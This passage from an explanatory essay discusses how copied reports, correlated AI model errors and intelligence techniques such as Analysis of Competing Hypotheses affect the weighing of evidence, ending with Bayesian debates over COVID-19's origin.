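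*Individuals vs. BARD* evaluates software, funded by the US intelligence community's research agency, that helps groups build such networks. AI models have had some success at filling in the tables of published networks, where the arrows were already drawn, but in a new dispute the adviser has to work out where the arrows go.

### People count duplicates too

Separating evidence into items can make people worse at noticing that two items give the same information. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), an intelligence technique in which the analyst rates each item of evidence against each hypothesis in a table. Some of the items were perfectly correlated, so anyone who knew one already knew the other.

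People using ACH tended to rate the two cues as if they were fully independent. Making the redundancy more obvious made this worse, according to two of the researchers (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*). They suggest that ACH encourages people to copy repeating patterns. This makes sense, because two identical cues deserve identical ratings when considered one at a time, and the table has nowhere to record that the second is redundant. A method that broke Bayes' theorem into separate factors also failed to handle the correlated evidence. An AI adviser that lists a ratio for each item of evidence has the same problem unless it also says which items overlap.

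### Many web pages, one source

An AI adviser that searches the web will often find copied reports. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. Some links were false, mostly because of shared boilerplate such as login pages, but removing the boilerplate barely changed the share. The true amount of copying is probably higher, because the sample left out near-copies of many articles and the detector missed all 600 copies that AI models had reworded.

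They also showed AI models false claims about invented people, whom the models could know nothing about. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims when it saw one report and 71% when it saw three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, the figures were 21% and 90%. A note saying that the reports were all reprints of one story made no significant difference to either model. Both models are small.

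The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted to the note, but too strongly. It accepted 64% of the claims after seeing a single report, and none after seeing three copies with the note. By the chain formula, the two extra copies have a ratio of 1, so the acceptance rate should have stayed at 64%. Without the note, it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, which is how a lightly rewritten press release would appear. Exact repeats may be easier to handle, since *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested discounted them heavily.

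A model can also identify that two reports share a source and still count them as independent. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 papers about medical trials. For a migraine drug, GPT-5.5 correctly identified which of two further papers came from an independent trial 10 times out of 10. But when it weighed the evidence in a separate conversation, it counted a second paper from the original trial as independent corroboration 5 times out of 5. The same happened with two other drugs. In two later sets of papers, telling it to group the evidence by trial reduced the error from 4 times in 5 to none.

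Models differ widely in how much the independence of reports affects their verdicts. In *What Counts as Evidence?* by Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), models chose between two conflicting accounts. Changing whether the reports were independent shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 55 and GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1. GPT-6 Sol's choices instead followed the sources' past reliability completely. These scenarios have no correct answer, so a small shift isn't necessarily a mistake.

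When told how reports depend on each other, the best recent models can calculate their combined weight almost perfectly. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses small artificial problems in which two sources each send three reports and each report is right 65% of the time. If the errors within a source have a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from it are worth 1.70 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.6, they are worth 1.27. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both on low reasoning effort, matched these values almost exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, treated the same reports as worth 2.64 and 2.18.

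Shao and colleagues also tested the common remedy of telling the model to count each source once. When the three reports were independent, this made the two strong models less accurate because they discarded good evidence. The instruction hurt Haiku when the reports were independent but helped it when they were pure copies, switching from harmful to helpful somewhere between correlations of 0.3 and 0.6. It would be better to ask the model how much each further report adds.

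But they stated the dependence outright in their prompts. In a real dispute, the adviser has to find out who copied whom, and web pages often don't include that information.

### Asking again, or asking several models

A user who doubts one verdict might ask the same model ten times, or ask ten models. If the answers' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ answers contain about as much information as

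$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. However many answers the user collects, this never exceeds $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.5, for example, ten answers are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under 2.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) found that repeated answers from one model tend to share mistakes, while independently trained models make more varied ones. On 30 competition maths problems, a panel of different models picked the right answer from a set of candidates 57% of the time, compared with 37% for a majority vote among one model's answers. But on a broad multiple-choice test, the whole panel chose the same wrong answer 14% of the time.

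Measured correlations between models' errors show that panels of models provide far less independent evidence than their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on how one sentence bears on another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping.

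| Panel | Error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The strongest models had the most correlated errors, even though three different companies built them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one of their datasets, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies built them.

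Kohli's results show what this does to a unanimous verdict. If the nine models had made their errors independently, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time. They were actually right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity was worth odds of about 10 to 1, not 10,000 to 1. (The "right" answer here was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements.)

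A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model in the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best of them scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The number of independent votes doesn't measure accuracy, however. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes, but their majority was right 93% of the time. A larger panel that included weaker models with more varied errors had more independent votes but was no more accurate. Someone choosing a panel should therefore give accuracy priority over diversity.

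All these correlations come from questions with known answers. On a contested dispute, nobody can count the models' errors, and the models have probably learned from many of the same articles, including some that copied each other. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that if every model works from the same fixed representation of a case, no statistic computed from their answers can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one. If five models all rate the bookkeeper as probably guilty, finding out who had her door card would help much more than asking a sixth model.

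## Structured analysis in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies have long had to deal with copied, conflicting and invented reports. Many teach structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures for comparing explanations, rather than Bayes' theorem. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), the table-based method that led people to count duplicate evidence twice.

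### After September 11 and Iraq

American agencies failed to prevent Al Qaeda's attacks on 11 September 2001. They then wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which was part of the reason the US invaded in 2003. Karvetski and Mandel recount that some of the most important evidence for that judgment came from an informant code-named Curveball, who had made up his account of working on biological weapons.

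*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, reports that several inquiries put most of the blame on the agencies. A 2004 law required US analysts to use structured techniques. The new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued tradecraft standards, known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, and appointed an ombudsman to monitor the quality of agencies' reports. The standards include describing how good sources are, expressing uncertainty, separating facts from judgements and considering alternatives. Britain made similar reforms.

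The agencies adopted the techniques because they seemed sensible, and hardly anyone tested them. A 2009 US government handbook called ACH highly effective without citing any evidence. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that the agencies had still made little effort to measure whether the techniques improved analysis.

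### How ACH works

The CIA analyst Richards Heuer designed ACH to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to settle on a favourite explanation and then look for evidence that supports it. The full version has eight steps:

1. List all the hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Going along each row, rate how consistent the item is with each hypothesis, from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent).
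4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis whose total is closest to zero is the most likely.
6. Check whether the result depends on how a few critical items are interpreted.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. List future observations to watch for.

Steps 1, 6 and 8 would improve almost any analysis. Most of the problems are in steps 3 to 5. In a published example, hypothesis A has the ratings 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH counts only the negative ratings, so A scores −2 and B scores −1. B therefore ranks higher, even though four of the five items fit A better.

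Bayes' theorem requires probabilities instead of ratings. Suppose ratings of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 mean that the evidence has a probability of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively, if the hypothesis is true.

| Item | Rating for A | Rating for B | Likelihood ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 |
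| 5 | −2 | −1 | 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 |
| Result | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |

If the items are conditionally independent, the evidence favours A by 2.5 to 1. ACH gets the opposite answer because it counts only the last item, which provides 1.6 bits of log-odds against A. The first four items each provide less than one bit, but together they provide 2.9 bits in favour of A.

Heuer's rule has some justification, because strong evidence for A is usually evidence that would be very surprising if B were true, and ACH counts that as a −2 for B. But ACH loses moderate evidence, where one hypothesis predicts an item well and the other neither predicts it nor conflicts with it. Much of the evidence in a contested dispute is of this kind.

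The rule also can't distinguish degrees of "highly inconsistent", because an analyst would write −2 for item 5 whether its probability under A was 0.1, as here, or 0.02. If it were 0.02, Bayes' theorem would favour B by 2 to 1, and ACH would be right.

Small differences in how people use the scale can reverse the result too. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against A and that three items count somewhat more heavily against B. Each analyst rates the five items −1, giving A a total of −5. The first analyst rates the three items against B −2 each, so B gets −6 and A wins. The second rates two of them −2 and one −1, so A and B tie at −5. The third saves −2 for stronger evidence and rates all three −1, so B gets −3 and wins.

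ACH also does not define "consistent". A British handbook correctly tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. But an analyst could just as easily rate how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence, which is the same confusion as in the prosecutor's fallacy. ACH also has no step in which analysts state prior odds.

### Tests on analysts

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami published the most direct test in 2018. They randomly assigned 50 UK intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job, either to learn and use ACH or to work however they liked. The analysts read about a detained man from an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They learned how common each of 12 features was in each tribe (75% of the first tribe use social media, for example) and which features the man had. They then estimated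 the probability that he belonged to each tribe.

By Bayes' theorem, assuming that the features are conditionally independent, the answers are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Average error per probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between ratings of a feature's usefulness and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

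The four probabilities should add up to 100%, so both groups' estimates were badly incoherent, another instance of the unpacking effect. Random numbers between 0 and 100% would have been off by 33 points on average.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it, so the experiment doesn't show that ACH does harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely. The analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which features were informative, but this didn't improve their probabilities.

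Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the notes the same 50 analysts wrote while working. Those using ACH were less likely to use the base rates, meaning the tribes' shares of the population. This was a serious omission, because someone who ignored all 12 features and copied the four population shares would have been off by only 9.5 points, less than half the error of either group, and would have ranked the tribes almost correctly.

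The notes also show that the two groups worked more similarly than the design suggests. About 80% of the control group drew an ACH-style table unprompted, and most of the analysts told to use ACH didn't follow its rule of counting only the negative evidence. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a table is better than no table.

Real intelligence doesn't arrive as exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases that used words and codes instead. In each case, participants had to judge whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. They saw a background check, worded as "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants, graded with the letter and number codes that NATO uses for reliability and credibility. Participants had first stated what probability each of these terms meant to them, so the researchers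 could calculate what each person's own numbers implied.

Suppose a participant takes "likely" to mean 75%, and thinks that an informant of unknown reliability is right 55% of the time and a completely reliable one 95% of the time. The background check says that the suspect is likely a street artist. The first informant agrees, but the reliable one says he is a gang member. The odds that he is a street artist are

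$$\frac{0.75}{0.25} \times \frac{0.55}{0.45} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.19$$

so the probability that he is a gang member is about 84%.

ACH gave no advantage on any test of coherence. Both groups gave different answers to cases that differed only in swapped labels, and both stayed closer to 50% than their own numbers justified. The ACH users also tended to treat an almost worthless report as evidence for whichever hypothesis the informant had named.

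Experiments have also found little evidence that ACH reduces confirmation bias, as it is supposed to. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) criticized most research on the bias for using abstract tasks with only a few items of evidence. In a 2008 paper, the same team reported that ACH reduced the bias in non-analysts but not in analysts, although the study had only 24 participants in four groups. Martha Whitesmith tested the form of ACH taught to UK analysts on a disguised version of the Iraq weapons case. Her chapter *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020) reports no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or on the influence of the order in which evidence arrives.

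Analysts may not have much of this bias to begin with. In one of two experiments that Dhami and four colleagues published in 2024, 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets chose between pairs of hypotheses. Judging by their choices, 66% weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% counted only the supporting evidence, and 15% counted only the contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. When the credibility of the evidence changed, 98% of the first group changed their answer appropriately, compared with 73% of the second and 33% of the third. The third group had only nine people, so its figure is very rough.

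The other experiment, on 161 students and staff at a British university, tested the layout of the table. People who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence than people who saw the standard ACH layout. This might be because a row lets the reader see all the evidence about one hypothesis at once.

### Correcting and averaging the answers

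In the tribe experiment, simple arithmetic helped far more than ACH did. If someone gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% for four hypotheses, the total is 120%. Subtracting 5 points from each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%, which is the nearest set of answers that adds up to 100%. This correction cut the analysts' average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each answer by the total instead cut it to 13. After the correction, the ACH group was about as accurate as the control group, so its extra error had come mostly from totals that were too high.

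Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, 61% less than at the start. Averaging the answers of just three analysts gave much of the benefit.

These gains are less impressive than they look. Averaging random answers reduced their error by a similar proportion, because random answers average out to about 25% for each tribe, which is only 13.5 points off. The analysts' final error of 9 points was barely better than the 9.5 points from copying the population shares. But averaging the analysts' answers steadily improved their ranking of the tribes, which averaging random answers didn't do, so the analysts had extracted some information from the features.

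ACH may even reduce the benefit of averaging. In the experiment with perfectly correlated evidence, the participants' averaged answers were more accurate before they used ACH than after.

Two other remedies, brief training and adjusting forecasts after they are made, have some support. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier study in which analysts gave the probabilities of two hypotheses and then chose between them. Only 53% consistently chose the one they had called more probable. After brief training with diagrams that split a number of imaginary cases into groups, 83% did. In 2014 Mandel and Barnes found that analysts' forecasts of world events were too cautious, and that moving the probabilities away from 50% removed much of the error. The same adjustment would make an overconfident AI adviser worse, so anyone correcting a forecaster first needs to know which way the forecaster errs.

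At US intelligence agencies, a classified prediction market that pooled many analysts' estimates produced substantially more accurate forecasts than conventional analysis of the same questions. But *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022) describes how the agencies have struggled to get such forecasts into their regular reports.

### What ACH is still good for

Supporters of ACH can reply that it is meant to rank hypotheses and keep analysts honest, not to produce accurate probabilities. But in the tribe experiment, ACH users ranked the hypotheses no better than the others did. The argument about honesty is stronger, because a completed ACH table lets a reviewer see, years later, which hypotheses the analyst considered and which item of evidence ruled out each rejected one. Heuer also argued that the table shows exactly where analysts disagree.

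The tests also couldn't measure the benefit of step 1, an important part of the technique, because participants received a complete list of hypotheses and all the relevant evidence. Real analysts have no such list, and overlooking a hypothesis can do more damage than scoring it badly, as the case of Lucia de Berk shows. In a small sample of intelligence reports, Artner and colleagues found that reports using structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes, although their assumptions and logic weren't always clear. This suggests a benefit but doesn't prove one, because analysts who choose such techniques may be more thorough anyway.

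Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami see no reason why analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) should help with messy problems when it doesn't help with tidy ones. Their argument is convincing for ACH's scoring rule, which only gets harder to apply when the evidence is vague, but less convincing for the step of listing hypotheses, because in a tidy problem someone has already listed them.

### AI models and the tradecraft standards

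Intelligence and law enforcement agencies already use AI to translate, recognise faces and spot insider threats, and the FBI uses it to help evaluate tips, according to the Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024). It is less clear whether models can also do the analysis.

John Borek and Seth Marcotte graded reports by Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on the ODNI's rating scale for its tradecraft standards, and compared them with the work of human analysts. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) summarises the results. The models did best on analysing alternatives, explaining relevance and implications, and arguing clearly and logically. They struggled to describe the quality and credibility of sources, to express uncertainty, and to distinguish facts from assumptions and judgements. (Both have been updated since, so current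 versions may do better.)

This combination is awkward for a user who wants a probability, because the strong points make a report persuasive but the weak points determine how large a likelihood ratio should be. A model that calls Curveball a "source with direct access" and then argues flawlessly from his claims could score well on argument and still be completely wrong.

Tim van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, questions whether different graders would give a report the same score on the scale and whether that score measures good analysis. Marcoci and colleagues list consistent use of the standards as one of the directive's assumptions. If graders disagree about human reports, small differences between a model's score and an analyst's are weak evidence that one produced better analysis.

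In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a test of models using ACH. They took 988 cases from sources such as biomedical papers and accident reports, removed the conclusions and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses. Each model answered once directly and once after choosing from 12 structured techniques, including ACH. Another AI model then judged the answers in pairs, and the results gave each model a chess-style rating. Rankings by human experts mostly agreed with the judge's.

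Across all the cases, the techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by almost 60. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model, but judging by their figures, it also seems to depend on the task. With the techniques, 12 of the 15 models did better on the accident reports, but 13 did worse on the biomedical papers. The accident cases required a set of rival explanations, which is what techniques like ACH are for, while the biomedical cases required a single hypothesis.

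The techniques also introduced a new kind of failure. Some models worked out several plausible explanations in their intermediate analysis, then merged them into too few hypotheses in the final answer. Users can't tell this has happened from the final list alone, so it is worth asking for the intermediate tables as well.

The judge rated the hypotheses for qualities such as breadth, grounding in the facts and usefulness. It didn't check which explanation was true, and the models didn't give probabilities. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether ACH makes a model's probabilities more accurate, and the results with people give little reason to expect that it does.

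Intelligence professionals differ on the use of AI in analysis. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argues that AI tools can now test competing hypotheses at scale and that the standards should take account of this. *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), an article published by the CIA, warns that models may push analysts towards the most common interpretation, and that analysts under time pressure may accept it uncritically. The warning is plausible because different models often make the same mistakes. If every analyst consults similar models, a dissenting view could disappear before anyone starts comparing hypotheses.

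### Joining forecasting to structured techniques

In May 2026 the research organisation RAND published a proposal to combine the two traditions. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, recommend supplementing the existing techniques with forecasters' methods, such as numerical probabilities and carefully structured questions. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* describes a related five-step method, developed by RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, that combines forecasting with scenario planning.

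An AI adviser could keep the ACH table but fill it with probabilities. The first row would hold the prior probability of each hypothesis, including "something else". Each cell below would hold the probability of an item of evidence if that hypothesis is true, given the evidence in the rows above. A program would then multiply the probabilities in each column. Unlike forecasts, though, the adviser's verdicts might never be proved right or wrong.

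## Why Bayesian analyses of the origin of COVID-19 disagree

Several people have calculated probabilities for the origin of COVID-19, which remains unknown. Although they used much the same evidence, their answers range from near certainty that the virus came from an animal to near certainty that it leaked from a laboratory.

Doctors recognised the first cases of COVID-19 in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. Many of the patients had links to the Huanan Seafood Market, which also sold live wild animals. The natural-origin hypothesis is that an infected animal passed the virus to a person, at the market or elsewhere. The lab-leak hypothesis is that the virus escaped from research on bat coronaviruses, most likely at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

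Official bodies also disagree. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. In June 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization said the weight of the available evidence suggested a natural origin, but that it couldn't rule out a lab leak because China hadn't supplied the information it had requested.

### Rootclaim's method and track record

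The entrepreneur Saar Wilf founded Rootclaim and is its only funder. Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) describes a simple example of Rootclaim's method, an analysis of whether Vladimir Putin has cancer. Rootclaim starts with the base rate for Russian men in their sixties, 14.32%, and lowers it by 30% for Putin's healthy lifestyle and by 5% because his family has no history of cancer. It then applies likelihood ratios of 1/4 because he hasn't disappeared from public life for long periods, 1/2 because he hasn't lost his hair, and 6 because his face has become more swollen. This gives about 7%, which further evidence raises to 14%.

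Rootclaim says that new evidence consistently confirms its published analyses. In an Israeli murder case, Wilf concluded that the main suspect was probably innocent, and later DNA evidence seemed to support him. The example at the top of Rootclaim's track record page is much weaker. Rootclaim blamed rebels for a chemical attack in Syria that Western governments blamed on the Syrian government. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* (2024) explains that the supposed confirmation is a report by volunteer investigators with some connection to Rootclaim, and that those governments haven't changed their minds. A few selected cases couldn't show that Rootclaim is calibrated even if it was right about all of them.

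### The $100,000 debate

Wilf offers to bet $100,000 on any of Rootclaim's conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student who had never debated before, took the bet on Rootclaim's conclusion that COVID-19 probably leaked from a lab. Wilf and Miller agreed on two judges: Will van Treuren, who has a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the genetics of the virus and how to combine the evidence. The biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin argued Wilf's side in the second session.

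Both judges decided in favour of Miller. They based their decisions mostly on the evidence itself and treated the calculations as a supplement. Stansifer wrote about 30,000 words before adding a Bayesian calculation, and he doubted that such a calculation was appropriate. Van Treuren tried both intuition and Bayes' theorem and was relieved that they agreed. He thought Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because people still use intuition to choose the evidence and the numbers, and that intuition is harder to notice.

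Much of the debate was about facts that have to be settled before anyone can choose a likelihood ratio. For example, Wilf cited 92 possible cases from before the market outbreak. Miller replied that investigators had followed these up and rejected all of them. They had tested blood from 67 of the 92 patients and found no antibodies, although they warned in their report that antibodies could have faded by then.

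### Six estimates, 23 orders of magnitude apart

Alexander compared the calculations of Wilf, Miller and the two judges with his own and that of Daniel Filan, who had also watched the debate. A reader of the blog listed the results as base-10 logarithms of the odds of a lab leak:

| | Log-odds (base 10) | Odds | Probability of a lab leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilf | 2.7 | 500 to 1 for | 99.8% |
| Alexander | −1.2 | 16 to 1 against | 6% |
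| Filan | −1.4 | 25 to 1 against | 4% |
| Van Treuren | −2.5 | 320 to 1 against | 0.3% |
| Stansifer | −3.1 | 1,300 to 1 against | 0.08% |
| Miller | −20.7 | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 against | practically 0 |

The estimates span 23 orders of magnitude, so the highest odds are about 10²³ times the lowest. Alexander put the range at about 7 orders of magnitude without Miller, and at a factor of 50 among the four people who weren't debating. (The reader's list gives slightly different figures, 5.8 orders of magnitude and a factor of 80.)

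The 23 is misleading, because Miller made his numbers extreme on purpose. Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 for a lab leak, to show what the evidence would imply with no allowance for human error. Miller responded with a slide that multiplied about twenty improbable steps, many of them not independent, to get odds of more than 10²⁵ to 1 against a lab leak. When Alexander made his table, he used Rootclaim's adjusted figures at Wilf's request, but he kept Miller's original ones because Miller had never produced adjusted figures. Alexander later apologised for making Miller look unreasonable.

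The factor of 50 is a better guide to how much careful people can differ, but all four of the others had learned the evidence from the same 15 hours of argument. Wilf himself said in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone else in the world. If Miller's skill as a debater made his evidence seem stronger than it was, it could have shifted all four estimates in the same direction.

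All four were so far from even odds that a factor of 50 didn't change which side they favoured. It easily could in a closer case, since a factor of 16 is enough to turn an 80% probability into 20%. But people who reason without numbers may be no closer together. Someone who is 99% sure of a lab leak and someone who is 99% sure of a natural origin differ by a factor of almost 10,000.

It is also unclear how much the calculations influenced anyone's beliefs. Alexander's first attempt contained mistakes and gave a 99.999% probability of a natural origin. He planned to ignore that result and keep his estimate of about 90%. The corrected version gave 95%.

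### The cases at the market

The largest identifiable disagreement is about the market. According to Alexander, the first five confirmed cases and about half of the next 40 had links to it. Miller argued that about 1 in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked there, so if the virus had leaked from a lab and spread at random, there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that the first known case would be a market vendor. If the virus came from an animal, a market selling wild animals was an obvious place for the outbreak to start.

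Wilf replied in *COVID origins debate* (2024) that the natural-origin case depends entirely on this evidence, and that its real weight is negligible. He disputes both of the probabilities:

| | Probability of the market cluster if natural | Probability if a lab leak | Likelihood ratio for a natural origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | Close to 1 | 1 in 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| Alexander | 25% | 1 in 2,000 | 500 |
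| Wilf | Below 3% | At least 1% | Below 3 |

(Alexander started from Miller's 1 in 10,000, then divided the ratio by 5 because Wilf was so confident that it was wrong. This is equivalent to using 1 in 2,000.)

On a logarithmic scale, the difference between Alexander's ratio of 500 for the market and Wilf's ratio of 3 accounts for roughly half of the gap between their overall odds. If Alexander had used a ratio of 1 for the market, his odds of 16 to 1 for a natural origin would have become about 30 to 1 for a lab leak.

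Wilf's 1% is based partly on later outbreaks. When China had almost no COVID-19, several new clusters first appeared at seafood markets, including Xinfadi in Beijing. Nobody thinks animals started those outbreaks, so Wilf concludes that the virus spreads or gets noticed easily at such markets. Alexander answers that investigators traced most of the clusters to infected workers or imported frozen food. At Xinfadi, they found the virus on salmon from a stallholder's supplier. Wilf objects that frozen food also goes to many other places, and Alexander points out that outbreaks have started in some of those too, such as docks and warehouses.

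These outbreaks are a good reason to think 1 in 10,000 is too low, because that figure treats the market like any other workplace. They are weaker support for 1%, because an outbreak at a market that received the virus with its fish doesn't show how often an infected lab worker's contacts would start the first visible cluster at a market.

The 3% is also open to challenge. Wilf says that restaurants and other food handlers accounted for more animal-to-human infections than markets did during the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003. Alexander found articles from 2004 and 2006 in which scientists had already named live-animal markets as likely sources of new epidemics.

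The two sides also disagree about how the cases were found. If doctors had looked for patients with links to the market, a cluster there would be likely under either hypothesis, just as investigators who looked for incidents during Lucia de Berk's shifts were likely to find them. Authorities added a market link to the criteria for diagnosis on 3 January 2020. In a study conducted the day before, 27 of 41 known patients already had such a link. The official criteria therefore can't explain the cluster, but doctors may have informally suspected the market earlier.

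### The furin cleavage site

The strongest evidence for a lab leak, apart from the outbreak's location, is a short stretch of the virus's genome called the furin cleavage site. It lets a human enzyme cut the virus's spike protein, which helps the virus infect the airways. None of the virus's known close relatives has one. In 2018 the Wuhan Institute of Virology joined American scientists in a proposal to add such sites to bat coronaviruses.

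Miller replied that the funder had rejected the proposal, that the American partners were supposed to do that part of the work, and that the Wuhan institute had no known virus similar enough to start from. He also argued that the site looked natural, because no engineer had used its sequence before, virologists would have expected it to work badly, and other viruses have gained insertions of this size in nature. Deigin answered that the institute could have had unpublished viruses and that researchers might have chosen an unusual site deliberately.

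Wilf said he could have put the probability of the site evolving naturally at one in a million. He instead used a likelihood ratio of only 20 (Alexander gives 30 in another passage) to allow for mistakes in his reasoning.

Choosing a better number is difficult. It depends on how many viruses are evolving in wild animals and how often they gain an insertion in such a useful place. The genome has about 30,000 bases, but 1 in 30,000 is the wrong probability for an insertion in exactly the most useful place, because a virus with a useless insertion would probably never have caused a pandemic and nobody would be discussing it. Alexander thought neither side had calculated the relevant probability satisfactorily.

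### Allowing for model error

Wilf replaces a million with 20 because, he argues, a very small probability is valid only if the analysis behind it is right. He gives the example of a DNA match with a random-match probability of one in a billion. The probability that an innocent suspect matches is much higher than that, because the laboratory could have made a mistake or someone could have planted the evidence.

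The allowance can be calculated. Let $p$ be the stated probability of the evidence under a hypothesis, $m$ the probability that $p$ rests on a mistake, and $q$ the probability of the evidence if it does. The usable probability is the average over both cases:

$$(1-m)\,p + m\,q$$

Suppose that the stated probability is 1 in 10,000, that there is a 2% chance it rests on a mistake, and that the evidence would then have a probability of 0.3. The result is

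$$0.98 \times 0.0001 + 0.02 \times 0.3 = 0.006098$$

or about 1 in 164. Nearly all of this comes from the second term. Even if the stated probability were zero, the usable one would be 1 in 167, so arguing about whether it should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million is pointless unless the chance of a mistake is tiny.

Published work does contain mistakes of this kind. A 2022 paper by Pekar and colleagues gave a likelihood ratio of 62 for the theory that the virus had passed from animals to people twice. Correcting a coding error reduced the ratio to 4.3, and *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19* (Levin, 2025) reports that correcting further errors brings it below 1.

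However, the allowance depends heavily on the chance of a mistake, $m$, which is usually a guess. With $m$ at 0.1%, the 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 2,500, and with $m$ at 10% it becomes 1 in 33. Alexander also warns against applying a standard minimum everywhere. Someone could list 100 things that might stop the sun from rising tomorrow and, out of modesty, give each a 1% chance. The probability of a sunrise would then be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Some evidence is also extremely strong. When a lottery company pays out a prize, the winner has enough evidence to overcome odds of many millions to one.

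#### When only one side makes the allowance

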